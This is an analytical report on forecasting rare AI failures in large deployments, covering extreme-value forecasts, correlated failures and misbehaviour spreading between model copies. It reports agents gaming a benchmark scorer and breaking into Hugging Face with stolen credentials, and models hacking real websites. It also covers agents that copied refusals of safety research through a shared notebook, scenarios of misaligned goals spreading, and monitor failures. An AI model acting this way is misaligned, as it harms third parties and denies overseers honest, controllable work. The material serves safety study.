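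An absolute bound is much harder to justify. As a precaution, evaluators can draw half of all outputs from the deployed model and half from the substitute, and calculate the weights for the combined sample. No weight can then exceed 2, which rules out the enormous overestimates. But if the substitute never makes some kind of mistake, only the deployed model's half can reveal it. If there are 10,000 outputs and none of the deployed model's 5,000 contains such a mistake, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 in 10,000 on its rate, however low the importance-sampling estimate is. Without further assumptions, sampling from a substitute cannot give a tighter guarantee than the deployed model's outputs alone.

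The developer must also assume that the substitute covers every important kind of failure. They could support this assumption by building several substitutes in different ways and checking whether they agree, or by testing the method on similar events with known probabilities, as Yang and colleagues did with words. Agreement would be weaker evidence if all the substitutes came from the same list of known failures.

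Errors by the judge also limit how accurately a rare behaviour can be measured. If an AI judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the measured rate will stay near one in 10,000 even if the true rate is one in a billion. People can review the flagged answers and remove the false alarms, but they will still miss failures that the judge doesn't flag.

For a fleet, the developer also has to generalise from the tested prompts to all the others. Even if its estimates for 1,000 randomly chosen prompts were perfect, the sample would probably not include any involving the mirrored folders. To estimate how the AI behaves on such prompts, the developer must find them or extrapolate from the riskiest prompts it has.

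## Forecasting the riskiest input in a much larger deployment

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. A developer measures the elicitation probability of every test input, estimates how quickly risk rises among the ten riskiest, and assumes that the same pattern continues among inputs too rare for the test to include. Developers can use this method to predict failures that never happened in testing, but the forecast can be badly wrong if the deployment contains a kind of input that the test set lacks.

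### From a test set to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each of m test inputs.
2. Convert each p to a score, s = −ln(−ln p). Higher scores mean higher risk.
3. Rank the inputs by score and estimate the share of all inputs that are at least as risky as each one. For the riskiest of m inputs, the estimate is 1/(m + 1), for the second riskiest 2/(m + 1), and so on.
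4. Fit a straight line, ln S = a × s + b, to the ten highest scores, where S is the share of inputs at or above score s.
5. Set S to 1/n, where n is the number of inputs in the deployment, and solve for the score: s(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting this score back to a probability gives Q(n), the elicitation probability that about one input in n reaches.

Suppose a developer has measured the file-tidying assistant's risk on a few thousand requests. One request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The real method uses ten points, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

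The probability rose 100-fold when requests became ten times rarer. If it kept rising at that rate, it would be 0.01 for one request in 10,000, 1 for one in 100,000 and 100 for one in a million, which is impossible. The double logarithm in the score avoids this because, when s follows a straight line, the exponent of p shrinks by a constant fraction with each tenfold growth in n. Here it shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, so the next exponents are 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19.

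| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.002 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.017 (forecast) |
| 1 million | 0.065 (forecast) |
| 1 billion | 0.45 (forecast) |

Extending the line magnifies small errors in the measured values. The forecast for a million requests would be 0.013 if the probability for one request in 1,000 were about a third as large, at 10⁻⁴·⁵, and 0.20 if it were about three times as large. The developer therefore needs accurate estimates of very small probabilities, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that rare-event methods like theirs could supply them.

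### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n inputs of a deployment. The forecast is simply Q(n), or 0.065 for a million requests in the example.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, they find the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold and take 1/n. In the example, about one request in 51,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%, so a million requests would include about 20 of them.
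- *Aggregate risk* is, as before, the chance of at least one failure in the deployment. They estimate it by simulation, drawing elicitation probabilities from the test results for ordinary inputs and from the line for rarer ones.

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single input is very risky. If the line in the example describes all requests, a million of them would produce about 1.3 failures on average. The chance of at least one failure would be about 74%, even though the riskiest request would probably fail only 6.5% of the time.

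The right measure depends on how the harm would happen. Aggregate risk is the right measure when a single accidental failure would be catastrophic. Worst-query risk matters more if an attacker might find the worst request and keep submitting it. If each attempt had a 6.5% chance of success, 45 attempts would give the attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What extreme value theory contributes

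The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many random draws. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem does for the maximum of a large sample roughly what the central limit theorem does for its average. If the distribution of the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as the sample grows, that shape must be one of three. It is Gumbel when the tail thins out roughly exponentially, Fréchet when the tail is heavier, and reversed Weibull for some distributions with an upper limit.

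Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail. The share of inputs above a high score s is then

S = 1 − exp(−e^(−(s − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(s − μ)/β),

where μ and β set the location and width of the distribution. Taking logarithms gives ln S ≈ −s/β + μ/β, which is a straight line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. The scores themselves need not follow a Gumbel distribution, as long as their maximum tends towards one.

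The theorem does not determine which of the three shapes applies to a language model. Jones and colleagues chose Gumbel partly by analogy with training, where a model's average error on new text falls regularly as developers use more computing power. Drawing more inputs and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so they suggest that the highest risk found might rise in a similarly regular way. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but tests have to justify using it.

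The theorem also describes what happens in the limit, but not how large a sample must be to get close to it. A sample too small to include any mirrored folders would show only the tail of ordinary requests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. The researchers then used a model's token probabilities to compute how likely each prompt was to make it produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, without sampling any answers. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

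They divided the prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then compared the forecast for each deployment set with the highest probability they measured in it. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores, so it extrapolates from typical prompts as well as risky ones.

The forecasts missed the true worst-query risk by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), while the baseline missed it by 2.4 (a factor of about 250). The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the baseline was too low in 72%. With 1,000 test prompts, the average miss shrank to about 1.3 orders of magnitude.

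The average error, a factor of 50, gives a poor picture of a typical forecast. 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000. Some of the true probabilities were also so small that even a huge relative error would make no practical difference. For example, a forecast of 10⁻²⁵ for a true value of 10⁻³⁰ counts as a miss of five orders of magnitude.

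The forecasts of behaviour frequency used the probability of a keyword in the dangerous sentence, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. The gap is large because risk rises slowly in the far tail, so modestly underestimating the risk of the riskiest inputs means hugely underestimating how many inputs cross a threshold.

Counting only one specific sentence as a failure is narrow, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for the keyword. The forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the deployment would be no riskier than the worst test prompt gave an error of 0.47 orders, or a factor of about three.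 When the worst prompt's rate of answers with the keyword passed 50% in deployment but not in testing, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The largest deployment in this test had only 10,000 prompts.

The test that most resembled a fleet of differently instructed copies used about 100,000 system prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, with 15 different tones. Under each system prompt, the researchers asked the model being tested multiple-choice questions, 107 in all, about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer.

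The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But a developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test set makes the misaligned answer the more likely one. The advantage was smaller in those cases, with an error of 0.14 against 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. A model's answer to a two-option question may also differ from what it would do as an agent with tools.

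Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates in a similar forecast and report accurate predictions of both average and worst-case harm on unseen queries. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the other 70%, so the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. Forecasting harm in a deployment thousands of times larger than the test set is much harder.

The Claude models that Jones and colleagues tested all date from 2024, and nobody has checked their forecasts in the same way on deployments much larger than 100,000 inputs. They simulated up to 500,000 queries for aggregate risk, but only by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 prompts, so the larger deployments contained no new kinds of input. They argue that going from these sizes to billions requires only a little more extrapolation on the graph. In the worked example, however, the line extends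 from 1,000 requests to a billion, which is six tenfold steps, while the largest test of worst-query forecasts against separate prompts covered slightly less than three.

### Why a forecast comes out too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed where the errors come from. They split the difference between the forecast and the highest score in deployment into

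forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term,

plus a remainder that is small for some kinds of tail and can be as large as the rank term for others.

The *rank term* comes from chance in which inputs end up in the test set. With 100 test inputs, the method treats the riskiest as a one-in-101 input, but it may really be one in 40 in one test set and one in 1,000 in another. On the logarithmic scale that the line uses, it averages about one in 179. The tenth-riskiest averages about one in 10.6, very close to the one in 10.1 that the method assumes. The method therefore places the top score too close to the others in rarity, which makes risk seem to rise faster than it does, and the forecast is usually too high.

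This probably explains much of the overprediction in the original tests, where only 34% of worst-query forecasts for misuse were too low. Jones and colleagues noticed that the overprediction grew with the length of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum show that a different formula for estimating the shares in step 3 can remove the average bias but not the random variation, so two test sets from the same source can still give quite different forecasts.

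The *curvature term* appears when the true tail bends away from the line. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as inputs get rarer, and too low if they rise faster. Fitting the line to more than ten scores reduces the random variation but also includes more ordinary inputs, which can make a curved tail harder to forecast.

The *occupancy term* appears when the deployment contains a rare mode and the test set does not. All ten of the highest test scores then come from ordinary inputs, while the highest score in deployment comes from the rare mode. If the rare mode makes up a share ε of inputs, the chance that m test inputs miss it and n deployment inputs include it is

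(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

For mirrored folders, at one request in 100,000, a test of 1,000 requests and a deployment of a million, this chance is 99%.

Suppose the assistant is very safe except on requests with mirrored folders. Among the other requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹ and one in 1,000 has 10⁻⁸. For a deployment of a million requests, the line through those points gives a worst-query risk of about 2 in a million and an aggregate risk of about one in 10,000. These forecasts are low because the ordinary requests really are safe. But the deployment would also include about ten requests with mirrored folders, each with a 50% chance of failure. It would produce about five failures, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%.

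Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions of inputs can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their riskiest inputs, if the deployment is large enough. A developer who shows that test prompts closely resemble real ones overall has therefore not shown that the riskiest prompts are similar.

### Real conversations

The prompts in the original misuse tests were more uniform than those real users write. For each question, one model wrote all the prompts from one set of instructions, which probably left less room for a rare and very different kind of prompt.

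Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

One forecast used 250 prompts to predict the worst of another 2,050 for the smallest Qwen3 model. The highest probability among the 2,050 was 0.032, about 60 times the forecast. This set was chosen to illustrate a large error, and its underprediction was the ninth largest among 40 sets. Still, it shows that a forecast can be far too low even when the deployment is only about eight times the size of the test.

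The first word of a reply is a crude measure of harm, and these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Whether forecasts are too high or too low also depends on the behaviour. On WildChat, with test sets of 5,000 and deployments of 50,000, forecasts of reply length and of an automatic toxicity rating were too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this to scores levelling off near an upper limit. A developer therefore can't apply a correction for one behaviour to another.

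### Training a model to fail predictably

If ordinary inputs carry no information about a rare mode, a better formula for the line will not help predict it. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose changing the model so that the existing formula works.

The method repeatedly splits a large set of tasks at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. It calculates the forecast from the test set, compares it with the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The danger is that a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In a trial without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a harmful output rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks the part of each training signal that would raise a task's risk score. It also penalises changes to the model's ordinary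 behaviour.

Their first experiment was a password game. The system prompt gave a small Qwen3 model a secret password with an instruction never to reveal it, and each user prompt was an attempt to extract the password. Most of these prompts were moderately difficult attacks, but 0.32% contained text that software had optimised to break the model. The researchers trained on 33 passwords and tested on seven others.

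The second experiment used an agent that must reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid while avoiding traps. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% are full of them. Risk here means how far the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible score. In both experiments, the test set usually contained none of the rare tasks, but the deployment set almost always contained some.

| | Password game | Grid |
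|---|---|---|
| Size of test and deployment sets | 44 and 891 | 96 and 1,920 |
| Reduction in squared forecast error: | | |
| training for predictability | About 60-fold | 14-fold |
| training only to lower risk or raise the agent's score | Less than sixfold | 15-fold |
| correcting the forecast, same model | Less than sixfold | Sixfold |

On the grid, training for predictability did no better than ordinary training until the researchers also corrected each forecast using past errors. The reductions then became 52-fold and 26-fold. The agent also became safer, as its worst shortfall fell to less than a third of what it had been.

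The 60-fold improvement in the password game is less useful than it looks, because both kinds of training mostly solved the safety problem. They cut the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and no developer would care whether the forecast for a model that safe was off by a factor of ten.

A gentler version of the method better shows what predictability alone might achieve, because it keeps each task's risk close to its original level and is designed mainly to straighten the tail. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where a typical error therefore shrank by a factor of about 1.8. Forecasts improved for 33 of the 40 held-out sets of prompts.

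The method needs a training set about as large as the deployment it imitates, and that set must include the rare mode. A developer who already has examples of mirrored folders could test the AI on them directly. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small test sets, such as when new tasks arrive during deployment. They tested it only on new tasks of the kinds used in training, so there is no evidence that it would help predict an unknown rare mode.

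The model may also learn to lower the score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a version with four billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. A developer would need to run a similar check, with a measure that wasn't used in training, before relying on a forecast from such a model.

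### Whether forecasting rescues the averaging step

The forecast doesn't assume that every copy fails at the same rate, which is one of the averaging step's weakest premises. It uses the differences between inputs as evidence, and it can estimate aggregate risk even when a test has produced no failures. In the first worked example, a plain test of 1,000 requests would have only about a one-in-750 chance of showing a failure, but the line predicts more than one failure over a million requests.

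But the example also shows that the average is no easier to estimate than the tail. About nine-tenths of the expected failures come from the riskiest thousandth of requests, and a test of 1,000 requests would include about one of them. An error in the line would therefore also make the estimated average failure rate wrong.

The premise that tests resemble deployment becomes harder to satisfy, because the resemblance must extend to inputs that the test is too small to contain. Realistic prompts help, and Williams (2026) reports in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that simulations built from public chat data can still be informative about rates of misbehaviour in production. According to Eshra and colleagues, such simulations lose resolution when events are rare enough, which is where a forecast could be used instead. A developer could draw test prompts from a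 simulated deployment and fit the line to the riskiest of them, but the forecast would still miss any rare mode that the simulation missed.

Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the model. Real attackers look for whatever works and share it, so their prompts next month may come from a different distribution from this month's.

The forecasts are also still too inaccurate to support a strict limit. With 1,000 test prompts, forecasts of aggregate risk missed by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 20. If a safety case set a 0.1% limit on the probability of catastrophe, a forecast of 0.01% would not show that the system met it, because a 20-fold underestimate would put the true risk at 0.2%. The published method gives no margin of error, and Jones and colleagues list adding one as future work. The rule of three gives a much weaker bound but does not depend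 on the shape of the tail.

A high forecast is more useful to a safety case than a low one. If it predicts a serious failure within the first million requests, the developer has good reason to delay the release and examine the riskiest inputs, even though the forecast may be too high. A low forecast may mean that the model is safe or that the test set lacked a rare mode, and the developer cannot tell which from the forecast.

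Forecasts can be less accurate when they are used to compare options than when they are used to set absolute limits. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack prompts, one cheap and one expensive, on a fixed budget. This method identified the better option 63% of the time overall, and 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude. A developer might also use forecasts to decide which of several behaviours to investigate first.

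Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing the forecast after release. The developer would measure elicitation probabilities on real inputs, refit the line as the sample grew, and estimate how much longer the deployment could run at low risk. This would suit a staged release, because each stage could reveal kinds of input that the previous one was too small to include. The measurements would take little compute if the developer could read the behaviour's probability from token probabilities. But for an agent with a month of accumulated history, each measurement would require restoring that history and running the agent many times.

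The forecast does not support the premises that copies fail independently or that harm grows in proportion to failures. For instance, worst-query risk is the same whether one copy or thousands receive the worst query.

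## Failures that happen together and spread between copies

Copies can fail together because the same thing happens to all of them, or because one copy influences others. Either can cause many failures at once instead of a few over time, and a developer who tests copies one at a time will usually miss both.

### One bad day in 100

Suppose a fleet runs a million copies a day. On one day in 100, a shared condition such as a faulty update gives each copy a one-in-10,000 chance of failing. On the other days no copy fails. The fleet averages one failure a day, but users see about 100 failures on each bad day and none on the rest.

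A fleet of independent copies with the same average would have at least one failure on most days and almost never more than six.

The variance of the daily count shows the difference between the two fleets:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r],

where N is the number of copies, p is each copy's average failure probability and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two copies. Np(1 − p) is the variance for independent copies. The remainder comes from pairs of copies: there are N(N − 1) of them, counting each in both orders, and each adds r × p(1 − p).

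The correlation has a simple meaning here. If p₂ is the probability that a second copy fails given that a first one has failed, then

r = (p₂ − p)/(1 − p).

In the example, p is one in a million. Failures can happen only on a bad day, so if one copy has failed, any other copy has a one in 10,000 chance of failing that day. That makes r about 0.0001. Although r is small, each copy is paired with a million others, so the term in brackets is about 100. The standard deviation of the daily count is therefore 10, compared with 1 for the independent fleet.

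A larger fleet does not average this out. With 100 million independent copies, the expected count would be 100 a day, with a standard deviation of 10, or a tenth of the mean. With the shared condition, the standard deviation would be about 1,000, still ten times the mean.

Shared conditions also make clean test results weaker evidence of safety. If the developer ran ten million tests on a single day, it would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures, and the rule of three would then put the failure rate below 3 in ten million. The true average is more than three times that bound, and the rate on a bad day is more than 300 times it. To have a 95% chance of including a bad day, the developer would need to spread the tests over about 300 days.

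The variance also depends on how many copies the condition reaches. Suppose instead that 100 businesses run 10,000 copies each, and that each business's system prompt goes wrong on one day in 100, independently of the others. The average is again one failure a day, but the variance falls from about 100 to about 2, because copies at different businesses are uncorrelated. In the formula, r is then the average correlation over all pairs of copies.

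### Why identical weights make shared failures likely

A common-cause failure occurs when several parts fail together because they share a trigger, a defect or a source of information. For example, two pumps give little protection against a flood that reaches both. Copies of one model are an extreme case because they share every weight. If a web page misleads one copy half the time, it will mislead other copies in the same context at the same rate. Human employees who read the page would vary more in how often it misled them, because they have different histories.

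A mistake in how people set up the copies can expose all of them at once. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Anthropic ran an evaluation 141,006 times in which its models had unintended access to the open internet. The models hacked real websites in three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs with the same mistake would probably have produced none. Anthropic found the incidents only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

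Safeguards can also fail from a shared cause. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one setting left all of Anthropic's traffic from human-feedback vendors, about 133 million exchanges, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology from May 2025 to April 2026. The same setting switched off the log of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the safeguard and the log that could have shown it was missing failed together. A retrospective review found no evidence of concerning misuse, but the system was not designed to rely on the absence of misuse.

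The same problem affects arguments that monitoring will catch a model that misbehaves repeatedly. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August report partly relies on such arguments. If a monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, it will catch at least one of 20 attempts 99% of the time. If it instead catches every attempt on a fifth of the company's systems and none on the rest, and all 20 attempts take place on one system, the chance is 20%.

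### How misbehaviour could spread after release

Unlike a shared cause, influence between copies can make the failure rate depend on the size of the fleet. Suppose each failing copy leads R others to fail, on average. If R is below 1, each original failure results in an average of 1/(1 − R) failures, including itself. That total is two if R is 0.5 and 100 if R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the failures can keep multiplying until few copies remain to influence.

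Suppose that 5% of the copies that read a failing copy's notes imitate it. In a test where five copies share notes, a failing copy has four readers, so R is 0.2 and the failure will usually spread no further. In a deployment where each copy's notes have 100 readers, R is 5. The imitation rate is the same in both cases, and a developer could have measured it correctly. The model is crude, since real copies differ in how easily others sway them, but it shows why a small test can miss the problem entirely.

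Developers also connect copies on purpose. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and an identical prompt to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, hoping that cooperation would make the search more effective. Isolating every copy would prevent spread, but it would also give up any benefit from cooperation.

In May 2026 Alex Mallen, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that influence between copies could change a model's goals as well as its habits. He describes a scenario in which a model is largely benign at release, but one copy adopts a dangerous long-term goal in some rare context, perhaps an unusually ambitious real-world task. Pre-release tests miss this because they do not include that context. The copy then passes the goal to others, and the misalignment, which at first depended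 on context, becomes coherent, meaning that it is shared across contexts and copies.

Mallen suggests several routes:

- Copies read one another's work in shared codebases and continue a misaligned pattern they find there, possibly without any copy intending it.
- Copies pick up the behaviour from the internet. His example is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.
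- A copy starts an unauthorised deployment inside the AI company, then alters the prompts, memory files or servers that other copies depend on.

Future systems might add shared long-term memory and training that continues after release.

The argument assumes that dangerous goals arise in some deployed contexts, that they last long enough to matter, that a channel connects the copies, and that nobody stops the spread in time. Mallen makes the second assumption because a copy with an ambitious long-term goal benefits from recruiting others to work on it. He also thinks this route requires less of a model than deceiving its developers throughout training, because the goal doesn't have to exist when they test for it.

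One objection is that a language model has no lasting state and sees only its current input. Mallen replies that whoever controls the input or the server can still change how every copy behaves. Another objection is that earlier deployments passed without such spread, so the next, slightly more capable model will probably be safe too. He accepts that this has some force if the deployments are similar, but points out that limits in capabilities such as stealth and long-term planning have held spread back, and those capabilities are improving.

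A copy might also make its attempt at a bad moment and get caught. Mallen thinks copies without a good opportunity might not try, which would concentrate attempts where they can succeed. This reply is weaker for copies whose goals end with their current task, because they cannot wait for a better moment, and he concedes they might take more risks.

Mallen considers deployment-time spread the most plausible near-term route to coherent misalignment, but still quite unlikely with the models of the time. The first assumption has the least evidence behind it, since the Grok episode involved a trait that spread in public, not a hidden long-term goal. The channel and the willingness of copies to follow one another were also largely conjecture in May, but two months later there was much more evidence about both.

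### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness. Two staff members of the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

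OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help where others could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting on this improvised message board. The next morning, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began to coordinate hundreds of others. Most of them were looking for ways to fool the program that scored their work.

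On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials, and early the next day it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. The agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Early on July 12 a large number of agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

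| Group | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Launched | Tens of thousands |
| Used the main message board | About 1,200 |
| Joined the attack | About 700 |
| Considered alerting people, in the records searched | 3 to 6 |
| Tried to alert people | None found |

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of the agents joined the attack. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. A safety case that used the overall rate would have underestimated the rate among those agents by a factor of more than 25.

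Impossible tasks were an important shared cause. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the required way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these. But an impossible task alone was not enough to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI spread 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, at least 6,000 had an impossible one, and at least four-fifths of those agents never did.

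The agents on the board also shared a false belief. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. Within hours of the board's creation, the agents knew how to produce a passing answer to any task and could have submitted it. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days, partly because of this belief.

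Some of this behavior did not require copies to influence each other. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, but OpenAI erased its messages on July 6 by replacing the system that hosted it. New agents set up another board less than a day after their runs began, about five hours before the board that became popular appeared. Two agents also separately invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. Stopping the founder of the popular board would probably not have prevented the incident, because other copies were likely to have the same idea.

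Other evidence suggests that the agents influenced each other. Wijk and colleagues used an AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as assigned by another agent and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. One agent's reason for carrying on with the attack, "task impossible, peers doing it," combines the shared cause with the influence of other agents.

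The investigators report that one agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. A third asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request a private dataset. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering. Copies could therefore draw each other into the attack and, in rare cases, hold each other back.

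The records have large gaps. They cover only agents that used the board, so they don't show how agents with impossible tasks behaved if they never found the board. They also leave out similar boards that agents had used in training since May, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that the agents falsified, apparently as small tests. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved, and the investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

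There was also no comparison group of agents that had the same tasks but could not see the board, so nobody can say how much of the 90% was influence and how much was similar copies reacting in the same way to the same opportunity. In Vaid's experiment, seeing a teammate's successful cheat more than doubled later cheating. This is cleaner evidence that influence exists, but on a far smaller scale.

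The incident strongly supports Mallen's claims about channels and imitation. It also suggests that catching one attempt may not prevent the next, since the boards came back after OpenAI erased them. But these agents' shared goal was to pass a test, and the investigation shows no sign that they acquired a lasting ambition they would have carried into other work.

### A refusal that spread through a notebook

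Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes several agents that kept a shared notebook while working on a safety research task. One agent's refusal to do the work went into the notebook, and others adopted it. thezvi lists the episode as a refusal to find innovative misalignment techniques, so the agents may have been objecting to work that would sound harmful out of context.

The automated scores still looked normal. After three days somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected, read the notebook and found the refusals. No safeguard had failed, and nothing dangerous happened. Anthropic was worried because the agents had held back effort on safety research without anyone noticing at first, and because the behaviour had spread from one agent to another.

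A refusal can be reasonable. But, as with the cheating in Vaid's experiment, a test that gave each agent an empty notebook would have missed the effect of reading another agent's entries. People found the cause fairly easily because the agents had written their reasons in plain text. It would have been much harder to find if the agents had copied the behaviour without recording why.

### Mixing models with different faults

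Engineers traditionally use diversity to guard against common-cause failure. A developer might run different models in one fleet, or use one company's model to monitor another's, hoping that a trigger that defeats one will not defeat the rest.

Suppose the fleet in the first example uses two models, with half a million copies of each, and each model independently has a bad day one day in 100. Bursts now involve about 50 failures instead of 100, but they happen about twice as often. With ten models, bursts involve about ten failures and happen on nearly one day in ten, and in both cases the average is still one failure a day.

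That is a clear improvement if 100 simultaneous failures do far more harm than ten separate bursts of ten. But if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, mixing makes things worse, because it raises the chance of at least one failure on a given day from 1% to nearly 10%.

Using a different model as a monitor can prevent harm from a first failure, but the benefit depends on how independent the two models are. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss the same failure one time in 10,000. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss it about one time in 200, or 50 times as often.

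In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program separately, then ran a million tests on each. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and programmers who had not copied one another made mistakes on the same ones.

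Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors on four-option questions would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. A company that combines the most accurate models, as it would probably want to, may therefore gain little diversity.

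Those were errors of knowledge and judgement, which models can share without sharing a tendency to misbehave. There is less evidence on misbehaviour, but it also suggests that different models share failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, different models tended to fail on the same prompt within a family of similar ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using several models with safeguards removed. rud.is reports that ten runs led to unsanctioned actions against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

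Those counts show that the same situation led models from two developers to the same kind of misconduct. Without the number of runs for each model, we can't tell which model is more dangerous or how strongly their failures correlate. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

A developer who wants credit for diversity in a safety case therefore has to measure it. The most direct way is to run both models on the same inputs and count how often the second fails on those where the first fails. Suppose the second model normally fails on one input in 1,000, but fails on a fifth of the inputs where the first fails. Both models then fail together a fifth as often as the first model fails, rather than a thousandth as often, as they would if their failures were independent. For rare and dangerous behaviour, the developer may have too few failures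 of the first model to make this measurement.

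## How much harm rare misbehaviour can do

To estimate the harm from a given number of failures, a developer has to know how much harm one failure can do. Bad advice to a distressed user harms that user and perhaps a few others, so the total harm grows with the number of such conversations. An agent that helped to release a dangerous virus could do enormous harm in one act, however well the other copies behaved.

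### Harms that add up over a large population

Some of the clearest published data concern users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of users and messages that show possible signs of three problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the user shares into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

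| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
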